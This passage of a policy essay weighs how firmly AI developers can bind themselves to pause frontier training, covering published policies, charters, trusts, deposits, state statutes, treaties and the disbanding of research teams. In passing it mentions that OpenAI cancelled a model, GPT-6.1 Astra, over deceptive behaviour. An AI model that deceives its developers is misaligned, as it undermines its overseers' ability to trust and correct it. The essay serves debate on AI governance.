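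The policy is also easy to change. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer propose a new version, and the board approves it after consulting an outside trust, which has no veto under the policy. The new version can take effect the day Anthropic publishes it. Between February and July 2026 the company issued four more revisions.

Anthropic says the pledge spurred the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that the company activated in May 2025. But its 2026 pauses came after it had dropped the pledge, so the company can evidently restrain itself without a binding promise. A promise is supposed to add protection for when the company no longer wants to restrain itself, and this pledge did not provide it.

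### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

OpenAI's 2018 Charter went further. It committed OpenAI to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The Charter suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. It is a statement of principles, not a corporate charter (also called a certificate of incorporation), which is the legal document that creates a company.

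OpenAI was then a nonprofit. When it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a public purpose alongside profit, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions in return for letting the plan proceed in October 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, reports that one concession requires the new company to adopt the Charter as its principles for carrying out its mission. In an earlier comparison, the campaign found that without that agreement the Charter's promise to stop and assist would have lapsed by default.

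The promise therefore formally still stands, but it is unclear whether OpenAI means to keep it. The company's new guiding principles, published in April 2026, don't mention stepping aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm the promise in its first annual report on its mission and to explain how it would carry it out. Even if OpenAI does so, the company would presumably decide for itself whether a rival shares its values and is close enough to AGI. With several developers within months of one another, it could nearly always decide that a rival doesn't qualify.

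The restructuring left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with more practical powers. It appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and met no pushback.

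Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can supervise the company well. Its members are part-time, and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff. Except for Kolter, the same people sit on the boards of the Foundation and the company. OpenAI had a year from the restructuring to name a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, and by September it had not done so. The campaign also wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive a stock listing, which is reportedly planned for 2027 or sooner. The committee's best-documented power is over releases, but a developer can train a model for internal use without releasing it.

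Fortune (2026) puts the Foundation's stake at 26 percent and Microsoft's at 27 percent. In the same article, the scholar Alnoor Ebrahim argues that OpenAI's changes put profit ahead of safety. The Foundation's right to choose directors does not depend on how many ordinary shares it owns, so its small stake matters less than it seems. The stake's value, close to $200 billion, is a greater concern. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* presents it as an advantage that the nonprofit will have more to spend on its charitable work the more OpenAI succeeds. But the Foundation may have to keep OpenAI from training, and the same stake gives it a reason to let training resume.

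Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have a clause in its certificate of incorporation that forbids training. Anthropic's certificate commits it to the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", which implies continued development. A company could add a prohibition. In Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, changing the certificate requires a board resolution and, by default, a majority of the shareholders' votes. The certificate can require a larger majority to remove a particular clause. The clause would still bind only the company, so its staff could leave for a competitor without one.

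### Anthropic's trust and who can overrule it

Anthropic gave outsiders part of the control over its board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. The trust owns Class T shares, which carry votes on board seats but no claim on profits. At first the trustees could elect one of five directors. This was to rise to three as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major decisions.

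By the time Anthropic applied to list its shares in October 2026, the directors the trust elects were to hold a majority of the board's seats. The trust can also remove these directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but a board it has chosen could.

This makes the trust a stronger check than a published policy. Management cannot replace the trustees when it disagrees with them, and the trustees, unlike OpenAI's Foundation, don't get richer if Anthropic resumes training. But the trust's main power is to choose directors, and it has no direct say over what Anthropic may train. To stop management from ending a pause, the trustees would have to install directors who would vote to continue it, and nothing obliges them to do so. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a good governance body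 but not like an AI safety body.

Shareholders can also change the trust. Anthropic explained in 2023 that a large enough supermajority could alter the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, but did not publish the thresholds. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gives them for the certificate in force before the listing. One route required 85 percent of all votes, excluding the trust's own. Another required several large majorities among holders of preferred stock, the kind that early investors usually buy. The LessWrong version of the post adds that the Class T shares seem to last indefinitely unless the trust converts them, and that Anthropic cannot strip the trust of its power while they exist. On that reading, management alone could not get rid of the trust, but a broad coalition of investors could.

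Anthropic went public in November, and the listing changed who holds the votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out the new structure:

- The trust elects and removes the majority of the board.
- The seven co-founders own a company, Founder LLC, with a single Class F share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
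- Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain limited matters.
- Public investors hold Class A shares with one vote each.

Each founder who stays has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that public investors can never outvote the seven founders on these matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the people who could remove this check are those whose work and wealth depend most on Anthropic's next model. Many of them also joined because they worry about AI, so they would not necessarily want to resume development, but the trust was supposed to make their wishes less decisive.

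The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that, under the filing, directors will serve staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, which makes a hostile takeover slower. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T stock disappears, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would still have to respect the company's public purpose, but this flexibility weakens a commitment meant to survive a change of mind.

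Anthropic's structure would make a prohibition in its certificate of incorporation fairly hard to remove. An amendment normally needs approval from the board, where the trust's directors have the majority, and from a shareholder majority, which the founders can supply or block. The trust's directors and the founders would therefore both have to agree to remove the clause, and to adopt it in the first place.

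### Money that a breach would forfeit

A developer can also make a promise expensive to break by placing money with a neutral agent, who would give it to a charity if the developer trained above a set limit before a set date. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have done this.

The deposit has to exceed what the developer would gain by resuming early. If D is the deposit, g the extra profit from each month of earlier training and m the number of months left in the pause, the promise holds as long as

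D > g × m

Suppose the pause lasts 24 months, resuming would bring in an extra $1 billion a month, and the deposit is $10 billion. At the start the developer would gain $24 billion by breaking the promise and lose only $10 billion. The deposit deters the developer only when fewer than ten months remain. A deposit that deterred it from the first day would have to exceed $24 billion, and the agent could return part of it every month.

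Leading developers can afford sums like that. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its money on hand at $131 billion, so a $10 billion deposit would be less than two months of revenue. But Mowshowitz also estimates that the company has committed to pay roughly $800 billion for computing, which works against restraint. Anthropic could use that capacity to serve customers instead of training, but a competitive model will make it easier to pay for.

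Contracts have two further weaknesses. First, American courts generally refuse to enforce a payment meant as punishment rather than as a reasonable estimate of the damage, so lawyers would have to structure the deposit as a conditional gift or something similar. Second, the parties to a contract can usually agree to change it. A charity that expects nothing if the developer keeps its promise would accept $2 billion today to release the developer from it. The contract would need a recipient that cannot make such deals, or an independent party that must consent to them.

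### What the current statutes demand

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations, a fifth of the baseline run's total. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. When Anthropic made its 2023 pledge, no law required a developer to follow its published framework.

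But a developer can amend the framework first. SB 53 requires it to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change. It needs nobody's approval and can act on the change immediately, so it could rewrite its framework and resume training the same day.

Companies also choose which promises go into the framework. OpenAI's long-standing safety policy is its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found that the older policy requires OpenAI to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of capability, and that it covers models OpenAI uses only internally. The newer document has no stopping rule and mostly covers models released to outsiders. SB 53's penalties apply to the newer document.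 Anthropic likewise keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework for these laws, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how much a promise outside the statute depends on the company, since OpenAI decided for itself what its own rule required. Its Preparedness Framework was supposed to specify safeguards for critical models before any model reached that level, but OpenAI designated Astra critical in cybersecurity without having specified them. It promised in August to update the framework, but restarted its largest training run before doing so. Not For Private Gain argues that the company improvised its safeguards under pressure.

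SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them. That rule could apply to a company that announced a pause and secretly kept training, but not to one that openly abandoned its pause.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has requirements close to California's and penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million in about eight minutes and $3 million in less than half an hour, so fines of that size matter to a company mainly because of the publicity.

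Neither statute forbids training a model, however large. A statute that did would bind a developer much more tightly than a company policy, and Amodei has asked for a law of roughly that kind. But a legislature can usually amend or repeal its own laws. New York changed the RAISE Act within months of its signing, and Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect. Congress could also override the state laws, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

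California voters can entrench a statute by adopting it themselves, which takes a simple majority. The legislature can't repeal such a law without another popular vote, unless the law's text allows it. These measures normally appear on the ballot only at the November elections in even-numbered years, so a developer that wanted the law gone might have to wait up to two years and then win the vote. That would be one of the longest waits of any instrument in the table. A federal law could still override the state law.

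The only federal measure is the accord that Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. It is voluntary (*Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, MercoPress, 2026), so a signatory could ignore it without breaking the law.

### Leaving a treaty

States make rules for one another by treaty, and most arms control treaties let members withdraw. A state that obeyed the limits until its withdrawal notice expired, and still had the baseline cluster, would need another 116 days to complete the baseline run.

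| Arrangement | Duration | Way out | Baseline run finished after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Indefinite since 1995 | Three months' notice | About 7 months |
| INF missile treaty | Unlimited | Six months' notice | About 10 months |
| MIRI's draft | Unlimited | Twelve months' notice | About 16 months, longer if the state gives up its chips |
| Austria's constitutional ban | Unlimited | Two-thirds vote in parliament | No fixed time |

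A state that wants to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and say which extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests", but nobody has to accept the explanation. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended it one day before the three months ended. When it revived its withdrawal in January 2003, it claimed it had to wait only one more day.

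In the INF treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they destroyed 2,692 of them. In February 2019 the United States announced that it would leave because Russia had built a forbidden missile, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Destroying the old missiles had taken years, but the United States tested a new ground-launched cruise missile, which flew more than 500 kilometres, only 16 days after the treaty ended. American engineers already had a suitable naval missile and had been able to prepare. A state leaving an AI treaty could similarly use the notice period to clean data and write code, and inspectors would not easily notice either activity.

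American law makes treaties harder to join than to leave. The INF treaty needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which approved it 93 to 5. A president later withdrew from it without a vote. A president could leave an AI treaty the same way unless Congress passed a separate law to prevent it.

Scher and colleagues want their AI agreement to last until superintelligence can be built safely, which they think could take decades. The version that MIRI published with If Anyone Builds It has no end date. A state can leave for the same kind of reason as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but must give twelve months' notice. During those months it would have to help inspectors ensure that it could not build prohibited AI after leaving, including by handing over its large chip clusters or making them unusable. That requirement would delay a departing state much more than the notice would.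 It is also the part such a state is least likely to obey, so whether it works depends on who physically controls the chips.

The two leading members could also loosen the rules without anyone leaving the agreement. Scher and colleagues chose a small Executive Council because fewer parties can change the agreement faster, and they expect governments to adjust the training limits over time. Since the council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could block looser rules, but no other member could stop them if both wanted to resume.

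Austria put its ban on nuclear weapons into constitutional law in 1999. Nobody may make, store, transport, test or use them there, and repealing the ban takes two-thirds of the votes in the National Council, the lower house of parliament, so a government with a narrow majority can't remove it. The ban has lasted, but it has hardly been tested, because Austria had no weapons programme to give up and had already renounced atomic weapons in the treaty that ended the Allied occupation in 1955, whereas the two leading AI powers would be giving up much more.

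Putting a rule in a constitution protects it against small changes of opinion, but a large change can still undo it quickly. The United States banned the making and sale of alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1920, which took two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Repeal required the same majorities, and it was ratified in 1933, less than ten months after Congress proposed it.

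### What binding costs

Investors would bear much of the cost of a binding halt. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion before the listing. If a halt of several years reduced that by only a tenth, shareholders would lose at least $150 billion. The loss could well be larger, since Anthropic told investors that it would fall behind its rivals if it did not "close the loop", which Mowshowitz takes to mean recursive self-improvement. A company that said this and then bound itself not to train could expect lawsuits.

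Those lawsuits would probably fail. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warned investors its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at their expense. Delaware law also protects the directors of a public benefit corporation when they weigh profit against the public interest, if they are informed, have no personal stake and do not act irrationally.

The same protection covers directors who decide to resume. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue them for neglecting the public purpose, and the shareholders suing must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth. A court hearing such a case would ask whether the directors had balanced the interests in a defensible way, and they could often satisfy it by pointing out that competitors were ahead. An attorney general with a written agreement, like the one OpenAI made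 in California, is in a better position to enforce a promise, but can agree to amend the terms and can be replaced at an election.

Rules can outlive the reasons for them. Austria's constitutional law bans nuclear power stations. The ban grew out of a 1978 referendum in which 50.5 percent voted against starting up a finished reactor at Zwentendorf, which has never run. A later government that wanted nuclear power for climate reasons would need a two-thirds majority to reconsider a decision that voters made by a margin of one percentage point. An AI developer under a ten-year ban on stronger models could face the same problem if, in the third year, researchers found a reliable way to make those models safe.

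A rule can become too weak as well as too strict. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If training methods improve threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that needs 10^26 operations today could be matched in three years with about 4×10^24, and the new model would escape the law. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but the legislature has to adopt them. Letting an agency change such numbers itself would be faster, but the agency could also use that power to end the restraint quickly. To prevent this, a statute could let the agency tighten a limit on its own but require a vote of the legislature to loosen it.

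## The case for disbanding research teams or closing the company

A developer bound by a charter or a statute still employs the people who know how to train its models, and they can start again as soon as the rule is lifted. If the team has been disbanded, the developer must first assemble a new one. Disbanding therefore lengthens the resumption formula's wait for people, which is close to zero in an ordinary pause. A developer can disband a team by dismissing its researchers, moving them to other work or closing the company.

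### The argument for closing down

The 2026 essay *A frontier AI company should shut down* calls for one leading developer, no matter which, to close and say publicly that it refuses to build something that could kill everyone. The essay cites earlier discussions of the idea, including Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025).

The hoped-for benefit comes mostly from how others would react. Developers often say that stopping is pointless because somebody else would build the same thing, but the author argues that governments could hardly ignore a company that gave up hundreds of billions of dollars because it thought its own product might end humanity. At least three AI companies have said roughly that they might prefer to slow down but their competitors would race ahead. A company that stopped anyway would show them that coordination might be possible. The author admits that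 a shutdown probably wouldn't bring good regulation by itself and sees a minimal chance that any company will try it, but still prefers it to racing while doing a little safety research.

Closing the company works only if the closure looks final. If the company kept its chips and weights and only sent its staff on leave, rivals might take the closure for a publicity stunt.

Several readers doubted that people would understand the signal. One expected people to say that the company had quit because it couldn't win. Another imagined a rival's chief executive telling investors that AI had become so powerful that a competitor had shut itself down, and that his own company had a safer method. There are few precedents to check these predictions against. A reader who asked AI models whether any company, such as a tobacco firm, had ever closed for similar reasons got no example. The closest case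 was the clothing company Patagonia, which stayed in business after its owners gave most of its shares to a climate nonprofit in 2022.

The author also offers a milder version, in which a company spends only on safety research and international coordination until its money runs out. A reader suggested an even milder one, in which Anthropic would pretrain no models after its current generation but would keep serving and improving the ones it has. In both versions the team stays together, as it did when Anthropic moved some of its technical staff to safety projects in 2026. Reassigning staff may be a good use of a pause, but it adds almost nothing to the time needed to resume.

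### Lost research, lawsuits and seizure

The company most likely to close over safety probably also does the most safety research, which would end if it closed. The author replies that this research does little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, and that much of the remaining work doesn't need frontier models. Researchers could study existing models or arrange access to other companies' newest ones. Many people in the field would dispute the claim that current research does little. Arranging access would also work better under the milder option than under a full closure, which would leave no staff to use it. Some problems also appear only in new models, such as the deceptive behaviour that made OpenAI cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

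Investors might sue a company that shut down voluntarily. The author believes that a shutdown would be legal for Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, but is less sure about OpenAI. The author also considers the fear of lawsuits a very poor excuse for risking everyone's lives. One reader thought that Anthropic could win such a case but doubted that Google could. A company can end its research without a shareholder vote, but dissolving a Delaware company takes a board resolution and a majority of the voting shares, so whether it could happen would depend on the trusts and special shares described earlier.

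The same reader raised a harder problem, which is that even if the company won in court, the American government might demand its weights, chips and research for national security and pass them to a contractor. Another reader thought there was about a 50 percent chance that this wouldn't happen, and doubted that the government could build an organisation as good at AI development as the leading companies. A government can't easily make researchers work for it, and if most of the team refused, the new owner would have a strong model but a poor chance of quickly building a better one. A company that feared seizure could also scrap its chips and delete its weights before announcing anything, though this might anger the government.

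### What a team knows that its files leave out

A large training run depends partly on tacit knowledge, the unwritten skill of its engineers. In 2022, Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, a language model, on about 1,000 GPUs. Over two months, hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts. When the model's error shot up, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and made the training program adjust the weights in smaller steps. Anyone can read what they did, but it is much harder to learn from a logbook when to step in and when to leave a run alone.

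Losing this kind of knowledge may amount to partial nuclear disarmament. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if design work stopped and the old designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent them to some extent, even with the documents. Physicists underestimated the difficulty of designing the bomb from the start. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the design would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand people.

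Dennis reports in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that American laboratories take roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 designers at that level. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its staff had all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, yet their first two tests failed. Inexperience was only part of the reason, because they were also trying new materials and designs. Pakistan reportedly received a bomb blueprint and enough enriched uranium for two bombs from China in 1982, but this seems to have done little to speed up its programme. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme fail more often, cost more and take longer, but probably doesn't stop it.

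Rebuilding a capable team probably takes less time in AI than in weapons design. Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with about a dozen researchers, many of them from Google and OpenAI. The company released its first model four months later, and in February 2025 it released Grok 3, which was close to the best models of the time. Those 19 months include the wait for a huge new data centre, so building the team took less time than that. But xAI hired experienced people, and a developer that could find only beginners would need longer.

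Few people have that experience. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom hundreds are critical. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to build a frontier model. This is one executive's impression, but the DeepSeek-V3 paper lists a similar number of authors, 199. A group that small is easy to break up, but a rival can also afford to hire all of it.

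### Where the people go

OpenAI came close to such a transfer in November 2023. Its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on a Friday. By Monday, Microsoft had offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees soon signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing and had a licence to much of its technology, so it could have put the team back to work quickly. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

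One reader of the shutdown essay describes this as a failed attempt to close OpenAI. The board never announced that aim. It said Altman had not been consistently candid with it, although one director, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. The episode shows how little a board can do against a staff that wants to keep working. A shutdown that the researchers supported would go differently, and another reader thought most of its value would come from their refusal to work on stronger models anywhere.

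A single employee who leaves can also take knowledge to a competitor. In May 2024 OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and joined Anthropic about two weeks later. He took safety expertise with him, but an expert in pretraining could have left for a competitor just as freely.

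California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids nearly all agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. Trade secret law still forbids former employees to take documents or pass on confidential methods, but they will remember which experiments failed, and their former employer would have trouble proving in court that they had used that knowledge. Dismissing a team can therefore speed up the company's rivals, much as selling chips does.

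A developer could pay people to stay away from competitors instead. Google DeepMind in London has reportedly kept some departing researchers on paid leave for up to a year. In California the same offer works only as long as the employee wants the money, because the employee can resign at any time. Measures that keep knowledge from rivals also tend to keep the team within reach of its old employer, and so do little for resumption time:

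| What happens to the team | Does its knowledge reach rivals? | Can the old employer get it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal without conditions | Yes, within weeks | Partly, at a price |
| A year's paid leave | Not while people accept the money | Yes, within days |
| Transfer to safety research | Only as people resign | Yes, within days |
| Paid retraining for another field | Less, if the new work appeals to them | Less each year |
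| A legal ban on the research everywhere | Only in secret | Only after repeal or in breach of the law |

Retraining researchers for another field comes closest to the uninvention that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe, because their skills fade without practice. It would take years, though, and the researchers would have to prefer the new field to the old one. Nobody appears to have measured how fast the ability to carry out a large training run fades. A researcher's knowledge would also become outdated if rivals kept going, but not in a worldwide halt, since nobody would be improving the methods.

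### Restricting the research itself

A ban on research would still apply to people after they changed jobs, a restriction no employer in California can impose by contract. The research restrictions in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also cover anyone who funds, teaches, publishes or supervises banned work. Each country would set up an agency to tell researchers what is banned and to punish violators.

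Governments would also have to check on each other. American and Chinese officials could interview former researchers on restricted topics, with each researcher's own government watching to prevent misconduct. They could also track where those people work and place auditors inside risky organisations such as former AI companies. Whistleblowers could receive money and asylum.

Such monitoring looks affordable because Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. If each interviewer saw one person a day for 200 days a year, 25 interviewers could meet all 5,000 technical staff annually. Covering the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences would take 350 interviewers. But millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and interviewing ten million annually would take 50,000 interviewers. Tracking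 researchers is therefore practical only while dangerous work requires rare skills. The drafters admit that a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers might escape notice.

The legal precedents come mostly from nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about designing these weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person is a private citizen with no access to government files. The US Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech. It might have ruled in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case. Information about AI would be harder to censor, because much of it is already public or in private hands.

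Scher and colleagues say penalties may have to be severe, but they expect most researchers to want legal, paid work, so a ban on funding and publication could stop much of the research without arrests. Biologists voluntarily accepted limits at the 1975 Asilomar conference, where they agreed to guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Those guidelines let them continue most of their research, whereas AI researchers who work on general capabilities might have to give up nearly all of theirs.

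### What paying Soviet weapons scientists achieved

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would sell their skills to countries such as Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to found the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which began paying these scientists for civilian research in 1994. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* reports that by 2011 the centre had supported more than 2,700 projects and about 76,000 scientists with over $850 million in grants, or about $11,000 per scientist, including equipment and other project costs. By 2022 the total had passed $1.4 billion, according to ISTC (2022), but by then the centre was also funding projects in other parts of the world.

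According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the US Congress's audit office, senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, while the average Russian wage was about $4. But in 2000 only about 6,500 of an estimated 30,000 to 75,000 senior scientists worked on American-funded projects at the Moscow centre and its sister centre in Ukraine. Three-quarters of those 6,500 spent four and a half months or less on the projects that year, and auditors had no right to check what they did the rest of the time. The National Academies noted in the 1990s that most scientists on ISTC grants still worked for institutes engaged in weapons work. Some of them may therefore have continued with it.

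A similar programme run by the US Department of Energy often paid the wrong people. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined 97 projects involving about 6,450 scientists and found that more than half had never claimed any weapons experience. About 972 were born in 1970 or later, too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. The auditors also couldn't confirm many of the 2,790 lasting private-sector jobs the department claimed to have helped create. The department credited one Russian institute with 350 of them, but the institute counted 160 employees, mostly part-time. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, which is the reverse of uninvention because it gave the old specialists people to teach.

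The best evidence that the grants worked comes from a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) found that about a fifth would consider working in a state such as North Korea or Iran. According to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball, 12 percent of those who had received Western grants would consider it, against 25 percent of the others. Grants from Russian sources had no such effect. However, the ISTC programme paid for this survey of its own results, and the atomic energy ministry kept the researchers out of its institutes. Scientists who sought Western grants may already have been less inclined to work for such states.

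According to Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, few weapons scientists had sold their secrets by 2000, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. Nobody knows how much of this the grants explain. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, however, describes a former director of a Soviet biological weapons laboratory who offered his services to the Chinese embassy in 1992 because he was desperate for work. Some knowledge also left through teaching. Parrish and Robinson (2000) report that in 1998 Russia closed a training course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg.

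Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the ISTC, partly because it feared espionage and partly because it thought the work was finished, since most of the Soviet-era scientists were dead or retired. It left in 2015, and the centre moved its head office to Kazakhstan.

For AI, the purpose of such payments would have to change. The ISTC tried to keep scientists from moving by keeping their institutes alive, which preserved much of the ability to build weapons. An AI programme modelled on it would protect against poaching but keep the teams ready to resume. It would also have to outbid much richer employers. In 1994, a physicist in the former Soviet Union had few legal offers that could match a grant of several times the average wage, whereas Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers more than $100 million in 2025. Those offers would shrink if a worldwide ban made the work illegal, so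 payments would cost far less alongside a ban than in place of one.

### When AI systems do the research

Tacit knowledge can sometimes be built into machines and software. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one skilled technician to do it, but now laboratories buy a machine. Something similar has happened with large training runs. Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on about 16,000 GPUs and counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, because software handled the rest.

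A developer that dismisses its researchers but keeps its strongest model still has a system that can read the old logs, write training code and run experiments. AI agents also leave written records of their work, so files now hold some of what a team used to know by experience. If such systems let one person do the work of ten, 15 people could do the work of a core team of 150, and the developer could rehire that many in days. Disbanding a team would then add much less time to a restart unless the developer also deleted its best models.

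Automated AI research would also weaken research bans. Scher and colleagues warn that AI able to automate much of AI development could find more efficient methods faster and so offset limits on hardware. Officials can interview a few thousand people and track their jobs, but they can't monitor agents running in a data centre that way. The shutdown essay also predicts that a pause would be much harder once an autonomous AI researcher exists, because progress could be too fast for policymakers to keep up.

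One reader saw an opportunity in the same development, because researchers about to lose their jobs to AI might support a halt and could move to safety work. Until then, their pay and careers depend on the work continuing.

### What it costs

Staff would lose their salaries and much of the value of their shares. Paying all 5,000 technical staff of the leading companies $1 million a year each to stay out of frontier work would cost $5 billion a year. Paying only the 150 most critical staff $10 million each would cost $1.5 billion. Both salaries are guesses. Either sum is less than a third of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter, although a company that closed would lose that revenue.

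Investors would lose far more, because most of Anthropic's trillion-dollar valuation reflects models it has yet to build. If the company closed, shareholders would receive whatever remained of its cash and the proceeds from selling its assets after settling the claims of creditors and customers.

In the milder version, how long the money lasted would depend largely on computing contracts. Anthropic's $131 billion in cash could pay 5,000 safety researchers $1 million each for 26 years. The SpaceX contract, at $3.1 billion a month, would use up that cash in about three and a half years if Anthropic couldn't get out of it. Selling access to existing models would help until customers left for better ones.

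If a company closed, its users would have to switch to another model at once. Most could find one quickly, but businesses that had built products around Claude or GPT would have to test and adapt them again. One reader pointed out that the replacement might be less safe, for instance easier to trick into giving dangerous help. How much safety research would be lost depends on who hires the researchers. If other developers hired them for safety work, much of it could continue, but at companies that had decided not to stop.

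## The case for keeping restraint reversible

A company that closes, scraps its chips or deletes its models gives up something it may later have good reason to want back. Many people who favour slowing AI down see that as a mistake, because they want governments and companies to be able to stop and to start again when the evidence changes.

### Brakes before a halt

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, set out this position in a 2026 essay. He supports "building the brakes", meaning giving the world the ability to slow AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. He also thinks a wiser and better-coordinated civilisation would already be restraining AI development considerably. His doubts are mostly about how long restraint between rival countries can last and who would control it.

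Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a single developer can restrain itself. It can burn a lead, using the months by which it is ahead for safety work without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race and accept falling behind. Burning a lead works only if the developer can resume before the lead runs out. A company that is three months ahead and needs four months to retrain a deleted model has dropped out, even if it didn't intend to. Leads are usually about that short, so scrapping chips or deleting weights could use up an entire lead.

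In June 2026, Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* for having the option to pause. It expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic wrote that a company could pause alone immediately, but that this would accomplish much less. It would change who leads without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. A credible pause would also need rules on what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic later delayed its own pretraining run without waiting for others, but only by weeks and on terms it could change.

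MIRI wants a much longer halt than either Carlsmith or Anthropic does, but its first request is the same. Barnett and Scher ask above all that humanity "preserve the option to halt". They call the technology, laws and institutions this requires an Off Switch. It could have several levels, covering different kinds of AI activity for different lengths of time, and governments could build it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. In April 2026 MIRI repeated that governments should start by building the Off Switch if a halt is not yet politically feasible.

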